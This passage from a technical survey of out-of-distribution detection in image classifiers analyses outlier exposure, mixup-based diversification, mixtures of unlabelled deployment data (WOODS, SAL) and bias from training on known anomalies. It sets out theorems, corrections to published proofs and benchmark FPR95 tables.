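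For a class of detectors that can fit everything, the shift error also does not reflect transfer to new kinds of input. The best training detectors can give any output where neither D_in nor D_aux has any probability, and the worst of them accepts all OOD inputs there. The shift error is then the share of test inputs that are OOD and lie outside the region D_aux covers. If half of the test inputs are house numbers and D_aux contains none, the shift error is 50%, however many other kinds of input D_aux contains.

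The inclusion would hold under a different assumption, that the class contains a detector that makes no errors on the ID data or on any of the outliers. The best detectors for the larger outlier set are then those with no errors on it, and they have no errors on the smaller set either. This argument also works for small classes, including the 32 detectors above, and it allows for transfer. In the earlier example, the detectors accept everything from 0 up to some limit, the outliers lie between 2 and 3, and the OOD data lie between 1.5 and 1.8. Adding outliers between 1.1 and 1.2 reduces the shift error to zero, while adding outliers between 6 and 7 changes nothing, even though both additions count as more diverse under the definition.

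Even where the inclusion holds, Theorem 2 compares upper bounds rather than errors. With only textures as outliers, the learner may happen to choose the detector that rejects all five kinds, which has no test error. With street scenes added, it may choose one that accepts house numbers. The shift error then falls from 40% to 30%, but the test error rises from 0% to 10%. The proof also treats the empirical and reducible errors as negligible for both outlier sets. If the number of outliers is fixed, adding classes leaves fewer examples of each, which can increase those errors.

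### Blending pairs of outliers

Mixup is a standard way to create new training examples by averaging two existing ones. Applied to outliers x₁ and x₂, it gives

x̂ = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂,

with a weight w between 0 and 1. Yao and colleagues assume that if x₁ and x₂ belong to different semantic classes and w is not too close to 0 or 1, then x̂ belongs to neither class. Lemma 1 concludes that blending adds new classes to the outliers, so Theorem 3 can apply Theorem 2 to the blended set.

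The assumption does not guarantee that x̂ belongs to a new class. Outliers at 2 and 4 average to 3, where there may already be a third class. More seriously, x̂ may be an ID input. If the ID data are at 0 and the outliers are split evenly between −5 and 5, half of all random pairs have one outlier on each side, and their equal-weight average is 0. If there are as many blended outliers as ID examples, the best detector still accepts inputs at 0. If there are three times as many, it rejects the ID data, because 37.5% of the training data are outliers at 0 and only 25% are ID examples.

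The Gaussian model of Chen and colleagues has the same problem. Its ID data lie about 256 from the centre μ, and its useful outliers lie on all sides at a distance of 320. In 65,536 dimensions, two random outliers lie in nearly perpendicular directions from μ, so an equal blend of them is about 320/√2 ≈ 226 from μ. This is closer than the ID data, so any ball around μ that accepts the ID data also accepts the blend. Outliers on all sides help locate the ID data, but they also make a blend more likely to fall among the ID data.

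Photographs may be less vulnerable, because the average of two pictures looks like a double exposure, and CIFAR contains few of those. But the theorem is then of little use for ordinary OOD data. A photograph of a house number is not the average of two web images, so blending does not reduce the shift error on house numbers for a hypothesis class that can fit everything. Any improvement there must come from how the network generalises.

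DiverseMix draws the weight w from a beta distribution that depends on the network's current scores. On average, the outlier that looks more like ID data gets more weight. With the CIFAR settings, energy scores of 11 and 7 give the first outlier an average weight of 60%. With the ImageNet settings, confidences of 0.5 and 0.3 give it 88%. The method therefore adds variety while still partly favouring hard outliers, as mining methods do.

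### Fewer images or fewer classes

The most direct test of the idea, by Yao and colleagues, used CIFAR-100 as ID data and a downsampled ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, as auxiliary outliers. They first kept all the classes and reduced the number of images in steps to 10%, and detection remained relatively stable for all methods. They then kept the number of images at 10% and reduced the number of classes from 1,000 to 100, which raised the number of images per class from about 128 to about 1,280. Every method became clearly worse. The result supports variety over quantity, but it would also follow from the density-ratio guarantee, since removing classes reduces coverage.

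*DOS*, a paper on diverse outlier sampling by Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, also found that the number of outliers had a limited effect. With ten ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 990 as outliers, ordinary outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 23.78% with all the outliers and 26.12% with a quarter of them.

Their method tries to select outliers that are both varied and hard. In each training step, it groups candidate outliers into as many clusters as the batch has places, using the network's features scaled to equal length. It then picks the outlier from each cluster that the network finds hardest. Without the scaling, outliers with large features would dominate the clustering. The table compares this with random selection and with always selecting the hardest outliers. All three used a loss with an extra class for outliers, and the figures are average FPR95 in percent:

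| ID data | Auxiliary outliers | Random | Hardest | *DOS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 300,000 web images | 39.9 | 50.2 | 24.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Shrunken ImageNet | 7.6 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 ImageNet classes | 990 ImageNet classes | 28.5 | 52.6 | 20.7 |

Selecting only the hardest outliers (greedy selection) was worse than random selection in every row of the table. Jiang and colleagues found that the hardest outliers are unevenly distributed. When they divided the web images into six clusters, greedy selection took almost twice as many from one cluster as from another.

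### What blending achieved

On CIFAR-100, Yao and colleagues report an average FPR95 over six test sets of 8.51% for diverseMix, 15.14% for POEM and 19.54% for ordinary outlier exposure. On CIFAR-10, the figures are 1.92%, 2.54% and 9.66%. The CIFAR-100 results for diverseMix varied widely between test sets, with an FPR95 of 0.01% on one set of scenes resized to CIFAR format but 26.55% on the scenes of Places365.

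The baselines are uncertain. Jiang and colleagues used the same type of network, outlier collection and six kinds of test data as the diverseMix paper, but obtained 10.0% for ordinary outlier exposure and 6.9% for POEM. Both results are more than eight points better than those in the diverseMix paper, a larger difference than the one between POEM and diverseMix. The POEM figures in the diverseMix paper come from Ming and colleagues' original publication, not from new runs under identical conditions.

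The ablation is more informative because it changes only the outliers. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (DivOE) includes similar experiments with brief fine-tuning and Tiny ImageNet as outliers. This table gives FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from both papers. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, and AugMix combines several distorted versions of a single image.

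| Change to the outliers | Combines different images? | diverseMix paper | DivOE paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 16.30 | 27.67 |
| Random noise | No | 19.94 | 26.16 |
| AugMix | No | – | 25.40 |
| CutMix | Yes | 15.95 | 28.46 |
| Mixup | Yes | 12.56 | 25.70 |
| diverseMix | Yes | 8.51 | – |

Plain mixup helped in both papers. In the diverseMix paper, it accounts for roughly half of the improvement over unchanged outliers, and the score-dependent weights for the rest. Whether mixup helps because it creates new semantic classes is less clear. CutMix also combines two classes, but it made little difference in one paper and was slightly harmful in the other. AugMix, which keeps the content of an image, did about as well as mixup.

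The diverseMix paper also reports two different results for random colour changes, which do not alter the content of the outliers either. The FPR95 on CIFAR-100 is 24.36% in the main text and 14.47% in the appendix. If the appendix is right, changing the colours worked better than leaving the outliers unchanged, even though it added no classes.

Yao and colleagues also tested a larger problem, with 200 ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 800 as outliers. The table gives FPR95 in percent:

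| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, confidence | 70.35 | 54.51 |
| Outlier exposure | 59.12 | 54.95 |
| diverseMix | 59.81 | 48.58 |

Outlier exposure improved near-OOD detection by 11 points but did not help with far-OOD data, such as textures and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. Blending improved far-OOD detection and left near-OOD detection about the same. Yao and colleagues suspect that blended images resemble far-OOD data more. Eight hundred classes of ordinary photographs were evidently not varied enough for far-OOD detection, and a definition that only counts classes makes this hard to see.

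### Attempts to measure variety

If varied and hard outliers both help, measuring variety and difficulty separately would be useful. The DivOE paper tries to do this with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples based on how similar their members are. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first sample, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. It is zero if the samples are identical.

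The paper measures how informative a method's outliers are by their MMD from the original outliers, and how diverse they are by the MMD between two halves of the new set. On CIFAR-100, diversity was 0.113 for DivOE, 0.059 for unchanged outliers and 0.056 for two mining methods. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.304 for DivOE and at most 0.069 for the others. DivOE's outliers were less informative, which the paper attributes to the method altering only some of them.

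The MMD between two halves depends on how one divides the set. Suppose half of the outliers are at −5 and half at 5, and the similarity of x and y is e^(−|x−y|). The MMD is zero if each half of the set contains equal numbers of both kinds, but about 1.41 if one half contains all the outliers at −5 and the other all those at 5. Random halves of a large set have a small MMD however varied the set is. DivOE leaves half of its outliers unaltered, so dividing them into altered and unaltered images would by itself produce a high MMD.

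The measure of informativeness has a similar weakness because it responds to any change in the outliers, even one that does not bring them closer to the ID data. It rose steadily with the strength of DivOE's changes, from 0.0155 at strength 0.01 to 0.0439 at 0.5, although the paper warns that very large changes can destroy an image's content.

The DivOE paper also compares five outlier sets that it describes as differing in diversity. Each set combines the same 40,000 images far from the boundary with 10,000 images from a different range of boundary scores. The set with the highest-scoring images gave the best detection. Since the sets differ only in how close those 10,000 images are to the boundary, the experiment tests the effect of hard outliers more than the effect of variety.

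### Outliers from the same source as the ID data

A collection of outliers can contain many classes and still differ from the ID data in other ways. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that auxiliary outliers usually come from a different dataset, so a detector may learn to recognise the dataset rather than the content. For example, it might accept images that are as sharp as CIFAR images and reject those that are blurred like shrunken ImageNet images. This detector would still fit the training data if the outliers covered more ImageNet classes. In terms of Theorem 2, it remains in H\*_div and keeps the shift error high. Outliers from the same source as the ID data would rule it out.

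Shen and colleagues ran such a test for RecOE, their method of subspace learning with outlier exposure. RecOE describes ID data and outliers by two low-dimensional subspaces of the network's features. For each subspace, it scales an input's feature vector to length 1, subtracts the average for that group, and computes the squared length of the part that lies outside the subspace. This is the reconstruction error, E_in or E_aux. The detection score is

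S(x) = E_aux(x) − E_in(x).

Training makes each group easy to reconstruct in its own subspace and hard to reconstruct in the other. In a simple example that ignores the averages, the ID subspace is the first axis of a three-dimensional space and the outlier subspace is the second. The vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) has E_in = 0.36 and E_aux = 0.64, so its score is 0.28. The vector (0, 0, 1) is orthogonal to both subspaces, so both errors are 1 and its score is 0. A new kind of OOD input can therefore score lower than typical ID data without resembling the auxiliary outliers.

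RecOE lowered FPR95 from 61.94% to 36.32% and raised AUROC from 81.58% to 91.06%, compared with ordinary outlier exposure, when the ID data covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes and the outliers came from the much larger ImageNet-21K. Much of this improvement may come from describing the ID data well. A version with only the ID subspace had an FPR95 of 38.18%, while one with only the outlier subspace had 76.61%.

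In the same-source test, with 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers, RecOE lowered FPR95 by less than 6 points, but it also lowered AUROC by 5. This implies that the OOD inputs that still passed the threshold were harder to tell from ID data. On average, such inputs outscored at most 21% of ID images with ordinary outlier exposure and at least 27% with RecOE.

The fall in AUROC weakens Shen and colleagues' conclusion that their method does not depend solely on a diverse outlier set. The two experiments also differ in the number of ID classes, so they do not isolate the effect of variety. A cleaner test would keep the 100 ID classes and replace only the outliers with an equally large sample from ImageNet-21K.

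## Outlier sets that contain in-distribution data

A system in use receives the same kinds of OOD input that its detector has to recognise, so its own traffic could replace a stand-in collection of outliers. But these inputs arrive unlabelled, among ordinary ones. If a share π of the traffic is OOD, its distribution is the mixture

D_mix = (1 − π)·D_in + π·D_out.

The ATOM theorem also covered outlier sets that contain ID examples, but it relied on distances to separate them. The results below do not require the ID data to have a particular shape.

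### Ranking inputs without labels

Dividing the density of the mixture by the ID density gives

p_mix(x)/p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π·p_out(x)/p_in(x).

If π is above zero, the mixture ratio on the left side increases with p_out/p_in, so both ratios rank inputs in the same order. For π = 0.1, the mixture ratio is 0.9 for an input that never occurs in the OOD data (p_out/p_in = 0) and 1.9 for an input with p_out/p_in = 10. A detector trained to tell ID data from the mixture therefore has the same optimal ranking as one trained on labelled OOD examples. Scott and Blanchard introduced this reduction in *Novelty detection* (2009), and Blanchard, Lee and Scott fully developed it in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010).

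The argument also works when ID and OOD data overlap. In the earlier example, D_in was uniform from 0 to 1 and D_out from 0.5 to 1.5. With π = 0.1, the mixture ratio is 0.9 below 0.5, 1 between 0.5 and 1, and infinite above 1. A learner with only ID data cannot distinguish the first two regions.

Ordinary outlier exposure does not fully benefit from this, because its confidence also depends on the class probabilities. For example, suppose there are ten classes and λ = 0.5. One image never occurs under D_out, but its most likely class has a probability of only 70%. A second image clearly shows one class but is ten times as probable under D_out as under D_in. With pure outliers, the optimal confidence is 0.70 for the first image and 0.25 for the second. With the mixture, it is 0.51 for the first and 0.56 for the second, so the image that is more likely to be OOD gets the higher confidence.

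### The cost of a small OOD share

Blanchard and colleagues fix the share α of ID inputs that the detector may reject, then minimise the share of the mixture that it accepts. If α = 5% and OOD inputs make up a share π = 0.1 of the mixture, accepted ID inputs make up 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% of it. If a detector accepts 86.5% of the mixture, the other 1% must be OOD, so its false positive rate is 1%/0.1 = 10%.

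An error of half a percentage point in the accepted share changes this false positive rate by 5 points, or by 50 points if π is 0.01. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so offsetting a tenfold reduction in π takes about 100 times as many examples.

Their theorem covers classes of detectors with finite VC dimension V that contain, for every α, an optimal rule rejecting exactly that share of ID inputs. With n ID examples and m examples from the mixture, the false positive rate exceeds the best possible for that α by at most

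(c/π)·(ε_n + ε_m), where ε_k = √((V ln k + ln(1/δ))/k),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The share of rejected ID inputs may also exceed α slightly, but that excess has no factor of 1/π. The theorem does not specify the constant c. If it were 1, a million examples of each kind with V = 10 and δ = 0.05 would give a bound of 24 percentage points at π = 0.1 and 2.4 points for pure outliers.

Learning takes fewer examples if some rule in the class makes no errors. In *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) analyse a simple method for this case. The method picks the rule that accepts the fewest examples from the mixture among those that accept every ID example. It needs about V/ε examples of each kind, up to constants and logarithmic factors, to reduce the total error on the mixture to ε. A false positive rate of 5% at π = 0.1 corresponds to ε = 0.5%, so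 for a fixed false positive rate, the number of examples grows with 1/π instead of 1/π².

When no rule is perfect, the total error is much harder to control if π is unknown. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that a learner can then guarantee only that its error is at most some multiple of the best rule's error. This multiple is 9 at π = 0.1, and no method can improve on it in general. Blanchard and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the share of ID inputs that are rejected.

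Even unlimited data may not determine π. A mixture with 10% house numbers is identical to one with 20% OOD data if half of that OOD data is house numbers and the other half is ordinary ID images. But the data do give a lower limit. If a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs but only 86.5% of the mixture, then π is at least 1 − 0.865/0.95 = 8.9%, apart from sampling error. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper limit holds for all distributions. An operator can therefore show that OOD inputs are present, but needs further assumptions to rule them out.

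If π is zero, the mixture contains only ID data and no information about D_out. One suggested remedy is to add a small share of uniformly distributed points to serve as auxiliary outliers.

### Constrained training

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) introduced WOODS, which applies this reduction to neural networks. WOODS minimises the share of the mixture that the network accepts, under two constraints: the network may reject at most a share α of the labelled ID data, and its classification loss must stay below a limit. Smooth losses replace the counts of accepted and rejected inputs. Each constraint has a penalty whose weight grows while the network violates that constraint.

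Their guarantee for two ID classes has the same factor of 1/π but uses Rademacher complexity instead of VC dimension. They acknowledge that this complexity is usually trivial for deep networks, which can fit random labels. They argue that a trained classifier as the starting point, a small learning rate and a penalty on large weights restrict the network enough in practice, but the theorem does not establish this.

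### Filtering the mixture by gradients

Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first try to extract the OOD inputs from the mixture. Their method, SAL (Separate And Learn),

1. trains a classifier on labelled ID data and averages the gradients of its loss with respect to the weights;
2. computes the same gradient for each input in the mixture, using the classifier's own prediction as the label, and subtracts the average;
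3. finds the direction along which these differences have the largest total squared length, their leading singular direction;
4. scores each input by its squared length along that direction, and keeps inputs with scores above a threshold T as candidate outliers;
5. trains a detector to separate the labelled ID data from the candidates.

Suppose the gradients have two components, and the differences are near (3, 4) for OOD inputs and near zero for ID inputs. The leading direction is then about (0.6, 0.8). An OOD input with a difference of (3, 4) scores about 25, while an ID input with a difference of (0.1, −0.2) scores about 0.01.

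Theorem 1 of the SAL paper bounds both kinds of filtering error. Let R\* be the lowest possible ID loss, β a limit on how fast gradients change with the weights, and d the number of weights. With probability at least 0.9, the share of ID inputs that the filter wrongly keeps is at most

8βR\*/T + O((1/T)·√(d/n)) + O((1/T)·√(d/((1 − π)m))).

The first term comes from applying Markov's inequality to the scores of ID inputs, whose average is at most about 8βR\*. If that average is 0.01 and the threshold T is 0.2, at most 5% of ID inputs can score above T.

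The bound on missed OOD inputs depends on ζ. For every classifier with a low ID loss, the average gradients of the ID data and the mixture must be more than ζ apart. Apart from sampling terms, which grow as π shrinks, the missed share is at most

δ(T) = max(0, 1 − Δ/π)/(1 − T/M), with Δ = 0.98η²ζ² − 8βR\*.

M is an upper limit on the scores, and η is a constant between 0 and 1 that the proof can choose. Theorem 2 states that δ(T) is zero for a suitable η if

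ζ ≥ 2.011√(8βR\*) + 1.011√π.

Theorem 3 bounds the final detector. If L is the largest possible detection loss, the detector's risk exceeds the lowest possible by at most

3.5L·δ(T)/(1 − δ(T)) + 9(1 − π)LβR\*/(π(1 − δ(T))T),

plus terms that shrink with 1/√n and 1/√m. The second term contains (1 − π)/π because it compares wrongly kept ID inputs with genuine outliers, and a small π means fewer genuine ones.

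### A missing factor in the filtering theorem

The condition on ζ depends on the scale of the loss, which should not matter because multiplying the loss by 10 does not change the best classifier or the ranking of scores. This rescaling multiplies ζ and √(βR\*) by 10 but does not affect √π. If R\* is zero, any positive ζ can therefore satisfy the condition after enough rescaling.

The cause is an error in the published proof. The proof shows that the average score of OOD inputs is at least about Δ/π, then divides the scores by M to apply Markov's inequality, but does not divide the average by M. Suppose M = 100, T = 10 and every OOD input scores 5. Then Δ/π can be as high as 5, which makes δ(T) zero, yet the filter misses every OOD input. The correct bound on the missed share is

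(M − Δ/π)/(M − T),

which is near zero only if nearly all OOD inputs score close to the maximum. Theorem 3 uses δ(T), so it has the same problem.

ζ should be proportional to π, because the average gradient of the mixture differs from that of the ID data by π times the difference between the OOD and ID averages. Du and colleagues report a ζ of 4.18 at π = 1, which implies 0.21 at π = 0.05, slightly below the 0.23 required even if R\* is zero. But they report 0.91 at π = 0.05, possibly because of sampling noise or differences between training images and new ID images.

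The filter works in their experiments. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and 10% textures in the mixture, it wrongly kept 3.7% of ID images and missed 30% of textures. In a mixture of 1,000 images, it would keep about 33 ID images and 70 textures as candidates, which raises the OOD share from 10% to 68%.

At π = 0.05, almost half of the candidates were ID images, but the final detector's FPR95 was 5.77%, about the same as for larger π. The ranking argument helps explain this result, since the candidates form another mixture with a larger OOD share. The argument does not apply exactly, because the remaining ID images have unusual gradients and are not a random sample.

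*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) is a recent extension that replaces the leading direction with a median. It takes the median of each gradient component over the mixture and repeatedly removes the inputs whose removal brings the median closest to the average ID gradient. The paper reports an average FPR95 1.32 points lower than WOODS on CIFAR-100 and 2.60 points lower on CIFAR-10.

The theorem applies to an ideal filter that keeps exactly as many inputs as there are ID inputs in the mixture. The share of ID inputs this filter discards is at most π/(1 − π) plus a sampling term. For π = 0.1, the main term is 11.1%. Any selection of that size satisfies this bound, because each OOD input it keeps displaces one ID input, and there are only π/(1 − π) OOD inputs per ID input. Discarding inputs at random would lose only about 10% of the ID data. The bound therefore does not show that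 the median is useful.

### Results when the mixture matches the test

The main comparison in the SAL paper used CIFAR-100 as ID data and π = 0.1. For each row of the table, the mixture contained OOD images from the same dataset as the test. The figures are FPR95 in percent:

| OOD data in mixture and test | Outlier exposure | WOODS | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 1.57 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
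| LSUN scenes, cropped | 3.83 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Textures | 27.89 | 9.12 | 5.73 |
| Places365 scenes | 60.24 | 29.58 | 3.53 |
| Average | 18.89 | 7.80 | 1.88 |

These were the best results on this benchmark in 2024. The WOODS column shows a version with a small separate detection network; another version, based on the energy score, averaged 11.53%. Outlier exposure also lowered classification accuracy the most, to 71.65%, compared with 75.22% for WOODS and 73.71% for SAL.

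Detection can still be hard when the outliers in the mixture come from the same dataset as the test outliers. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 images as outliers in both the mixture and the test set, FPR95 was 38.92% for WOODS and 24.51% for SAL.

### In-distribution features within an outlier

A genuine outlier can also contain features of the ID classes, such as car headlights that resemble a cat's eyes. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Lei, Ji and Liu, 2025) models this with two features per class. An ID input contains at least one feature of its own class with a weight of 1 or more, while each feature in an outlier has a weight of at most 0.4. The two features of a class therefore add up to at most 0.8 in an outlier, so the largest logit can separate outliers from ID inputs if the network responds equally to all features.

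If the network has learned only one feature per class, the theorem limits the share of in-distribution (ID) inputs that are rejected to about half the share that show a single feature. For instance, if 20% of ID inputs show only one feature, at most about 10% are rejected. The theorem assumes, without proving, that training produces equal responses to the learned features.

Their method, MVOL, replaces outlier exposure's target of 1/K for every class with the network's own probability for that class, capped at a limit. Suppose a network with three classes predicts 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for an outlier and the cap is 0.30. The targets are 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, and the gradients on the three logits are 0.12, −0.10 and −0.02. Training lowers the first logit and raises the second more than the third. With uniform targets, the gradients would be 0.37, −0.08 and −0.28, so training would mainly raise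 the logit of the class that the outlier resembles least.

The cap also limits the harm from whole ID images among the outliers. If the network gives such an image a probability of 0.98 for its class and 0.01 for each of the others, the gradient on the largest logit is 0.014, compared with 0.65 for uniform targets. But a real outlier with the same predicted probabilities produces the same small gradient, so MVOL barely corrects the network's most serious mistakes.

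In their CIFAR-10 experiment with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, the benefit outweighed this cost. As the share of ID images in the outlier set rose from 0 to 30%, average FPR95 on six test sets rose from 18.0% to 37.7% for outlier exposure, but only from 17.3% to 20.7% for MVOL. WOODS stayed at about 22%. The main WOODS and SAL experiments used far more contamination, at 90%.

### When deployment changes

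The guarantees for mixtures have no outlier gap because they assume that the OOD data in the mixture has the same distribution as the OOD data in later use. If the distributions differ, the OOD part of the mixture is another D_aux, and the density-ratio guarantee applies only to the kinds of input that the mixture contained.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues tested such a change with the energy version of WOODS. They used CIFAR-100 as ID data and π = 0.1, and the table gives FPR95 in percent:

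| Test data | Energy score, no outliers | Web images in the mixture | Same OOD dataset in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 85.82 | 71.67 | 0.52 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 35.32 | 15.03 | 0.93 |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 79.47 | 59.27 | 0.38 |
| Textures | 79.41 | 61.38 | 17.92 |
| Places365 scenes | 80.56 | 64.19 | 37.90 |
| Average | 72.12 | 54.31 | 11.53 |

The runs with web images lasted 50 passes instead of 100, but that is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.52% to 71.67% on house numbers. Most of the benefit came from having the right OOD data in the mixture. The constraints were still useful with web images, since WOODS averaged 46.6% and ordinary outlier exposure averaged 73.6% on the same mixture. With pure web images, ordinary outlier exposure averaged 45.0%, slightly better than WOODS with the mixture.

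SAL's advantage over WOODS also shrank when the mixture contained web images instead of matching OOD data. On CIFAR-10, SAL's average FPR95 rose from 0.71% to 7.5%. WOODS had an average FPR95 of 9.6% with web images, and a higher AUROC than SAL on three of the five test sets. Changing only the image processing can matter too. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, SAL had an FPR95 of 43.11% on resized Tiny ImageNet images after training on a mixture with cropped ones.

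In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) independently tested WOODS on apple leaf diseases, giving it an even mixture of leaf photographs and unrelated ImageNet pictures. Its FPR95 was 85.8% on cars and 84.7% on flowers, compared with 30.6% and 21.2% for fine-tuning with the energy loss on the same ImageNet pictures without the leaf photographs. WOODS was also unstable at first, with a penalty weight rising above 20 and validation accuracy falling by 20%, until Shah capped the weight at 5, slowed the rate at which the penalties adapt and loosened the limit on rejected ID images.

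Collecting a new mixture can restore the guarantee, but new kinds of OOD input may be rare at first. If a new kind makes up 0.1% of traffic, the general bound requires 10,000 times as many examples to guarantee the same accuracy as it does for OOD data that makes up 10%.

The ID data can also change. If a new camera produces sharper pictures of the familiar classes, these pictures are more common in the mixture than in the labelled data, so the detector learns to reject them along with the OOD inputs. Mansouri and Ben-David show that the general problem can be hard when labelled and unlabelled ID inputs come from different distributions. In one such setting with k input dimensions and a margin parameter γ, the total number of examples must grow at least like (1 + 1/(2γ))^(k/2), up to logarithmic factors. For γ = 0.1 and k = 100, this expression is about 10^39.

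## When exposure to outliers makes a model worse

Auxiliary outliers can do harm even when they contain no ID data. Training on one kind of anomaly can make a detector worse at catching others. It can also lower a classifier's accuracy on valid inputs that look unfamiliar, such as noisy photographs of known classes. Training with uniform labels, as outlier exposure does, may also separate ID and OOD scores less well than training with softer labels.

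### Bias towards known anomalies

*Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on labelled anomalies. Each detector gives an input an anomaly score and rejects it if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is set so that the detector rejects 5% of normal inputs, and recall is the share of anomalies it rejects at this threshold. If the normal data are the ID data, recall is 100% minus FPR95.

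They define a detector's scoring bias as the highest recall that any detector in its model class can reach, minus its own recall. The highest recall is usually unknown, so they compare two detectors s and s′ by their relative scoring bias:

ξ(s, s′) = recall(s′) − recall(s).

If s trained on normal data alone and s′ also trained on anomalies, a negative value means that the anomalies did harm.

One of their experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, with tops as the normal data. The detector without anomalies was Deep SVDD, which scores an input by how far the network maps it from a central point. Its counterpart for labelled anomalies is Deep SAD. The table gives average recall in percent, and the last three columns show which anomalies Deep SAD trained on:

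| Test anomaly | Deep SVDD | Shirts | Sneakers | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9 | 71 | 11 | 69 |
| Pullover | 13 | 90 | 13 | 90 |
| Coat | 14 | 92 | 13 | 91 |
| Dress | 17 | 24 | 16 | 23 |
| Bag | 49 | 38 | 80 | 63 |
| Trouser | 32 | 7 | 31 | 5 |
| Boot | 92 | 29 | 100 | 95 |
| Sandal | 30 | 26 | 99 | 92 |
| Sneaker | 55 | 12 | 100 | 100 |

Training on shirts, which look much like tops, helped the network detect pullovers and coats but lowered its recall on boots by 63 points. Training on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, did almost no harm. Ye and colleagues found similar patterns with six models and three datasets. In measurements of mobile-network signals, training on an attack that resembles normal use raised recall on that attack from almost zero to 99% but lowered recall on a different attack from 99% to 38%.

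They suggest that anomalies close to the normal data force larger changes to the scores. In the earlier example, where the ID data is at 0, training on outliers at 5 can likewise replace a detector that encloses the ID data with one that misses anomalies at −5.

Using more varied outliers only partly solved the problem. Adding sneakers to the shirts restored recall on boots but not on trousers. Adding shirts to the sneakers lowered recall on trousers from 31% to 5%, even though this made the outliers more diverse by Yao and colleagues' definition. Their theorem does not rule this out, because it compares upper bounds rather than actual errors. The uniform outliers that Lau and colleagues add can improve detection of both known and unknown kinds of anomaly.

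These experiments have a single normal class and do not use the outlier exposure penalty, so the size of the effect may not carry over to classifiers. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (2023) argues that a classifier also inherits the bias of its auxiliary outliers and may be overconfident on OOD inputs that differ from them. The *AOE* experiments with 200 ImageNet classes as ID data are a mild example, since outlier exposure raised AUROC on near-OOD data from 83.34% to 84.51% but lowered it on far-OOD data from 90.13% to 88.21%.

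An extra class for outliers has a similar limitation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, trained with cups and skyscrapers as its outlier class. It detected bottles and cans as outliers, which are similar to cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### How many examples it takes to measure the bias

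Ye and colleagues also prove how many examples are enough to estimate ξ. Let F_0 be the cumulative distribution of a detector's scores on normal data, and F_a the same for anomalies. The threshold that rejects 5% of normal inputs is F_0⁻¹(0.95), so recall is 1 − F_a(F_0⁻¹(0.95)). Suppose scores on normal data follow a standard Gaussian distribution, so the threshold is 1.645. If anomaly scores are also Gaussian, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, recall is 64%. If training on other anomalies lowers that mean to 1, recall drops to 26%, so ξ is −38 percentage points.

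The theorem considers two fixed detectors and n validation examples, of which a share α are anomalies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate of ξ is within ε of the true value if

n ≥ (8/ε²)·[ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ)))·((2 − α)/α)² + (ln(2/δ)/(1 − α))·((ℓ_a/ℓ_0)² + (ℓ′_a/ℓ′_0)²)].

Here ℓ_a and ℓ_0 are Lipschitz constants of F_a and F_0⁻¹ for s, and the primed constants are the same constants for s′. The required n grows as ln(1/δ)/(α²ε²). The first part of the bracket comes from measuring recall and the second comes from setting the thresholds.

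With α = 10% and ε = δ = 5%, the first part alone requires about 5 million examples. But because the validation anomalies are labelled, the inequality behind the proof requires only about 14,000 of them for this part, or 140,000 examples in total.

The proof of the second part mistakenly divides by ℓ_0 instead of multiplying by it. Multiplying all scores by 10 does not change recall, but it makes the squared ratios 10,000 times smaller, whereas the product ℓ_a·ℓ_0 would stay the same. The error does not affect the dependence on ε.

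The theorem can be used to measure harm on a known kind of anomaly, given labelled examples of it. It cannot be used to predict which training anomalies will do harm or to measure the harm on an unknown D_out.

### Uniform labels and the separation margin

*AOE* argues that uniform labels are themselves a problem because they ignore which ID classes an outlier resembles. In its main example, the ID classes are cats, dogs and trucks, and the outlier is a school bus. The paper defines the separation margin as the difference in average score between ID and OOD inputs,

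Δ = E_in[S(x)] − E_out[S(x)],

where S is the confidence in the analysis. Average confidences of 0.95 and 0.30 give a margin of 0.65. The definition does not distinguish auxiliary outliers from later OOD inputs, so the analysis has no outlier gap.

AOE replaces the target of 1/K for every class with softmax(z/T), where z is the network's current logits for the outlier and T > 1 is a temperature. If the logits for truck, dog and cat are 3, 1 and 0, the network's probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the targets at T = 2 are 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. As T grows, the targets approach uniform labels.

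The paper's main comparison concerns the gap m between the two largest logits, which is 2 in the example. Let p_a and p_b be the network's probabilities for the two most likely classes, and q_a and q_b their targets. A gradient step of size η shrinks the gap by

η·[(p_a − p_b) − (q_a − q_b)].

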